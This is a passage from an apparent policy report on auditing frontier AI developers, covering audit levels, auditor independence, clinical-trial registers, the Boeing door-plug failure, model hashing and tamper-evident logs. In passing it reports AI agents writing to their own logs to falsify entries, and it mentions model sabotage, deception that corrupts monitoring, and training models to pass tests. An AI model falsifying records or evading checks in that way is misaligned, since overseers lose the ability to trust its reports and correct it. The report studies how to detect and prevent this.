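| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some model internals, training logs, safety records, staff in several departments | Problems in whatever it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
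| 3 (high) | Several years | Every model, and any system or decision | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model it examines is the one customers get, and can confirm whether the company followed its own release rules. Someone who suspected the company of cheating would need an audit at level 3 or 4. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for two rival countries to verify a treaty.

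In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at level 1. One example was METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For a review of this kind, METR received unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Judging by the arrangements since September, most outside testing still seems to be at level 1 or below, with one or two exceptions. METR's access at Anthropic looks like level 2, because METR's staff can examine internal systems directly and talk freely to employees. Level 3 would require complete access to every model, including the architecture, which Anthropic keeps off limits. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts as long as a level 2 audit but covers a much narrower subject, and its limits on talking to staff bring it closer to level 1. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, less than even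 a level 1 audit usually takes.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if companies and funders invested heavily in tools such as reliable records of computing use. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a company could meet the December deadline with level 1.

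### Who pays, and who is left to hire

Under the accord, each company will choose and hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues think that banning payment for favourable results is necessary but would not be enough. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Some other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each, so every client would exceed both limits. The firm could get below the limits by taking on other kinds of work, but then it would have less time to specialise in frontier models.

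Funding audits centrally, as in Gujarat, would not be expensive by the industry's standards. Two level 2 audits a year at each of the six companies would cost about $12 million at the lower end of the estimate. A levy on developers could easily raise that, and a public body could then assign the auditors.

METR depends on donors instead, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has disclosed that free use of AI companies' products and access to their unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Donations don't remove this incentive, because an evaluator still needs access to do its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. According to RBC-Ukraine, more than 200 researchers have signed an open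 letter calling for independent assessments, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

Personal ties are harder to avoid than financial ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Some METR staff have close relationships with people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies.

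Banning everyone with such ties would leave few people who could do the work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, estimates that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety and worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts in a small field will probably have met. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company but letting people who recently worked there help with specific technical tasks.

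The companies' worries about trade secrets could further shrink the supply of evaluators. One measure under discussion in October would bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If each of the six signatories wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would then need 36 different people. A consultancy could find that many people quickly, but it would struggle to find enough who could tell whether a model was behaving deceptively.

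## Records that let others check a gate

METR's six employees can look inside Anthropic's systems, but regulators, customers and rival researchers can't, so they need records to check what was tested, when, and what the company decided afterward. The best evidence on how such records work comes from clinical trials, which a public register has listed for over two decades. Outsiders have used the register to work out how many sponsors break the law.

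### Registering a trial before the result

Drug companies and researchers often publish only the trials that went well. A doctor who reads about two trials in which a drug worked, but never hears of three in which it failed, will overestimate how well it works. American law required sponsors to register some trials, but in mid-2004 drug companies had registered only 66% of the required trials, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

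That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced its own rule in *Clinical Trial Registration*. The journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a free public register by the time they began enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September that year to register. Each entry had to include a unique number, the treatment and its comparison, the outcomes the researchers planned to measure, the number of participants, the funder and the main dates.

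At that stage nobody knows how the trial will turn out, so the sponsor has no bad result to hide. If the researchers later report a different outcome from the one they planned to measure, anyone can see the change by comparing the paper with the entry.

The largest register, ClinicalTrials.gov, held 13,153 trials before the rule and 22,714 a month after the September deadline, an increase of 73%. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that it held more than 40,000 by April 2007. *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* quotes Deborah Zarin, who directed the register, as saying the "avalanche" began only after the editors' announcement.

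Part of the first jump came from a one-time rush to register older trials before the deadline. The editors' checks were also far from perfect. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study that found no registration for 28% of the trials published in ten leading journals. Many entries were also vague. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* reports that more than a third of a sample of trials from the committee's own journals lacked proper information on outcomes in the fields meant for it.

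### The legal duty to post results

A 2007 American law went further and required sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. People disagreed for a decade about which trials it covered. New regulations settled most of the disagreement in 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded all 316,342 trial records from the register and used the regulations' criteria to identify the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41%), late for 964 (23%), and not at all for 1,523 (36%). Companies did better than universities, and the US government did worst, posting results on time for 31% of its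 trials.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by the time of their study, but found no record of any fine. The government can also withhold federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, asked the FDA to send at least 250 warning letters a year and to fine sponsors that ignored them, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The agency agreed to publish its warnings but declined to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. By April 2026 it had sent 232 warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*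 page of notices listed no fine for any of the eight.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It said 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results. This is lower than the 36% in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable because the FDA did not disclose the period it examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out.

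The law seems to have had some effect even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results on the register for 46% of trials linked to seven universities, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under a legal or funder's mandate. The two groups differ in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, examined trials that companies had used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. All 41 trials covered by the 2007 law had results on the register, compared with 10% of earlier ones. The companies had good reason to comply because they wanted the FDA to approve their drugs. But 35 of the 41 trials had positive results, which companies are happy to post anyway.

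### Why outsiders could count the violations

Researchers couldn't calculate a compliance rate for New York's hiring law because employers that considered themselves exempt recorded nothing. DeVito and colleagues could calculate one for clinical trials because sponsors add a trial to the register when it begins, so a missing result is visible. The 2017 regulations also tied coverage to specific fields in the register, such as the type of product and the trial's location, so a computer program could identify which trials were covered. Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so they can't easily excuse a missing result by saying that their own entry was wrong.

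The register still doesn't show trials that nobody entered, and one field that sometimes determines whether the law applies is confidential. DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose status depended on that field, to avoid accusing anyone wrongly. But the register does include unreported trials that the law doesn't cover. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results in October 2020, and counted only four as subject to the American law.

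The journals' rule was much easier to enforce. An editor can check for a registration number in a minute and refuse to publish the paper without one. The FDA has to notice a missing result, send a warning, review the case, send a formal notice and then wait 30 days before it can seek a fine, and the sponsor keeps whatever it gains by withholding the result in the meantime. But registering a trial is also less work than posting its results, and less embarrassing if the drug failed, so enforcement probably explains only part of the difference.

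### The door plug that had no record

On 5 January 2024, a panel tore off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

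The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the fault to two days at Boeing's factory in September 2023. Workers opened the plug so that a contractor could repair nearby rivets. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the parts to put back and called for an inspection, but nobody created one. Someone closed the plug without its bolts on 19 September. The next day, an inspector gave final approval for covering the area after checking, without looking at the aircraft, that the rivet paperwork was complete.

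Investigators never established who opened or closed the plug, so they couldn't tell whether those workers knew how important the missing record was. None of the staff they interviewed said they knew who had done it. Security footage might have helped, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, according to UPI (2024), and the accident came 108 days after the plug was closed. The best evidence of the missing bolts was a photograph that employees had sent each other while discussing other work.

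Boeing's workers had created records for 62 other plug openings or removals since 2018, so they often followed the procedure. But the instructions were more than 50 pages long and contained more text on when a record was unnecessary than on when one was required. If a worker wrongly decided not to create a record, nothing alerted the inspector. Boeing had also failed to keep its paperwork up to date with the redesign of MCAS.

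Boeing has since designed a device that stops workers from fitting the wall panel over a plug that isn't secured, though the design still needed certification in May 2025. An AI developer could similarly use software that blocks a model from running for customers unless it matches an approved record, which would be more reliable than expecting engineers to remember a form.

### Identifying the model that someone tested

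An AI developer can replace a model in minutes, so the record must show exactly which version the evaluator tested. Part of this can be done with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one of a model's billions of numbers gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash if the formula is modern and sound.

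The evaluator can calculate the hash of the model it tested, and an inspector can later do the same for the file on the company's servers. If the hashes match, the files are identical. The company can publish the hash because nobody can reconstruct the model from it. Customers who use the model over the internet can't perform this check because it requires access to the servers.

A hash of the model file also doesn't cover the filters, tools or instructions around it, which can greatly change how a model behaves. An inspector who checked only the model's hash wouldn't know whether the company had removed a filter. The company can hash its instructions and filters separately, but it can't hash a search engine that another company runs, so the record has to describe outside tools in words.

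When a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, the model's hash changes even if its behavior stays almost the same. A new hash is therefore a reason to ask what changed, but it doesn't prove that the model has become more dangerous.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for an invented coding model. The hashes are shortened, and the limits are only for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
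|---|---|
| Model file | Hash 7c1e…b04 |
| Instructions and filters | Instructions version 14, hash 92da…e17; filter version 3, hash 05bf…a6c |
| Tools | Runs code in an isolated environment with no internet access |
| Evaluator | Named independent laboratory, assigned and paid by a public body |
| Access | Versions with and without filters; written reasoning; earlier test results |
| Test dates | 8 March to 2 April 2027 |
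| Results | Completed 6 of 50 simulated cyberattacks (limit 10); filter blocked 291 of 300 dangerous requests (minimum 285) |
| Not tested | Internet access; tasks longer than eight hours; requests in languages other than English |
| Decision | Approved on 9 April for use without internet access, signed by a named official |
| Later changes | 20 April: corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, no retest. 11 May: proposed internet access, retest required |

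In May, the developer wants to let the model use the internet. The model file is the same, so its hash still matches. But the tools have changed, and the evaluator had listed internet access as untested, so the developer must get a new test before customers can use it. With internet access, the model completes 14 of the 50 attacks, which is over the limit. The official refuses the change, and customers keep the April version.

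The "Not tested" row matters as much as the results because, without it, a reader might assume the April approval covered internet access. The signature also makes one person answerable for the decision, whereas nobody was answerable for Boeing's door plug.

### Deciding which changes need a retest

Existing rules often call for a new assessment after a "material" change, as the EU's Code of Practice and Google's framework do. The developer usually decides which changes are material, and the dispute over Google's Deep Think showed how much discretion that allows.

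A clearer rule would list the changes that always require a full retest, such as large-scale further training, a new tool that can act outside the company's systems, or the removal of a filter. A short set of automatic tests could be enough for moderate changes. A log entry could be enough for minor ones, such as a corrected spelling mistake, which would not justify a full test that takes 20 business days.

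The developer should compare each version with the last fully tested one, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed, as they could under the EU Code's exception for similarly safe models.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. A company describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and if the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This works best when the company can predict how its product will change. Frontier AI developers often can't predict what abilities further training will produce, so such a plan would suit routine updates better than new models.

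Someone also has to check that developers aren't calling major changes minor. Suppose a developer logs 100 minor changes in a year and 10 of them should have had a retest. An inspector who examines 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Sampling takes much less work than reviewing every change, but it works only if the developer logs them all.

### Logs that reveal tampering

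A company could also alter a record after an accident. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions of each entry, so sponsors can't hide later changes. Researchers used these versions to find that the main outcome had changed substantially between registration and publication in 17% of the trials in the sample from the committee's journals. Some of those changes may have had good reasons.

Hashes can give a private log similar protection if each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. They could also rewrite entry 41 and everything after it, so the company should send its latest hash to an outsider every day. A rewritten log would then conflict with the hashes the outsider holds.

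This method reveals changes to old entries, but it can't reveal entries that were false from the start or never made. It wouldn't have helped with the door plug, because there was no record to alter. It is also not enough when AI agents can write to their own logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did to falsify entries. A separate system that the agents can't reach has to record what they do.

Companies also need to keep the logs long enough to be useful. Boeing kept its footage for 30 days, less than a third of the time between the factory error and the accident. A sensible minimum for an AI model would be as long as anyone uses the model, plus several years for investigations and lawsuits.

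### What can stay secret

Drug companies feared that registration would reveal their plans to competitors. The editors answered that greater public trust would make up for this disadvantage, and Laine and colleagues reported three years later that registration had gone from uncommon to standard. American law lets sponsors delay posting results for products that don't yet have approval, but the public can still see in the meantime that the trial exists.

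AI developers can keep model files, detailed test questions and working attack methods confidential, because publishing them would help thieves, attackers or developers who want to train a model to pass the tests. A company could still publish the hash of a confidential test report and later show the report to a regulator, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the report since the hash was published.

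The public entry should at least name the model and the evaluator, give the dates, list the risks tested and not tested, and state the decision. It should also include every fact that determines whether the gate applies, or outsiders will face the same problem that DeVito and colleagues had with the confidential field. Opening the entry before testing starts would stop a developer from leaving a bad evaluation out of the record entirely.

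A public entry can still be inaccurate. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the register and the published paper in 74% of the large trials they examined. They could find the discrepancies because both versions were public. If an AI evaluator publishes its own report, readers can likewise compare it with the developer's entry.

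### Public registers of AI systems

Existing AI registers hold much less than this. China's public filing lists leave out test results and refusals. The FDA lists AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised, and the British government publishes records of some algorithmic tools that public bodies use. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but the duties for most of those systems haven't started. Its entries will include details such as the provider, the system's purpose and any certificate, but will have no dedicated field for safety test results.

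The nearest thing to a register for frontier models is the system cards that developers publish on their websites. Each developer decides what to include and uses its own format. Anyone comparing developers has to search release by release, as SemiAnalysis did for Chinese models.
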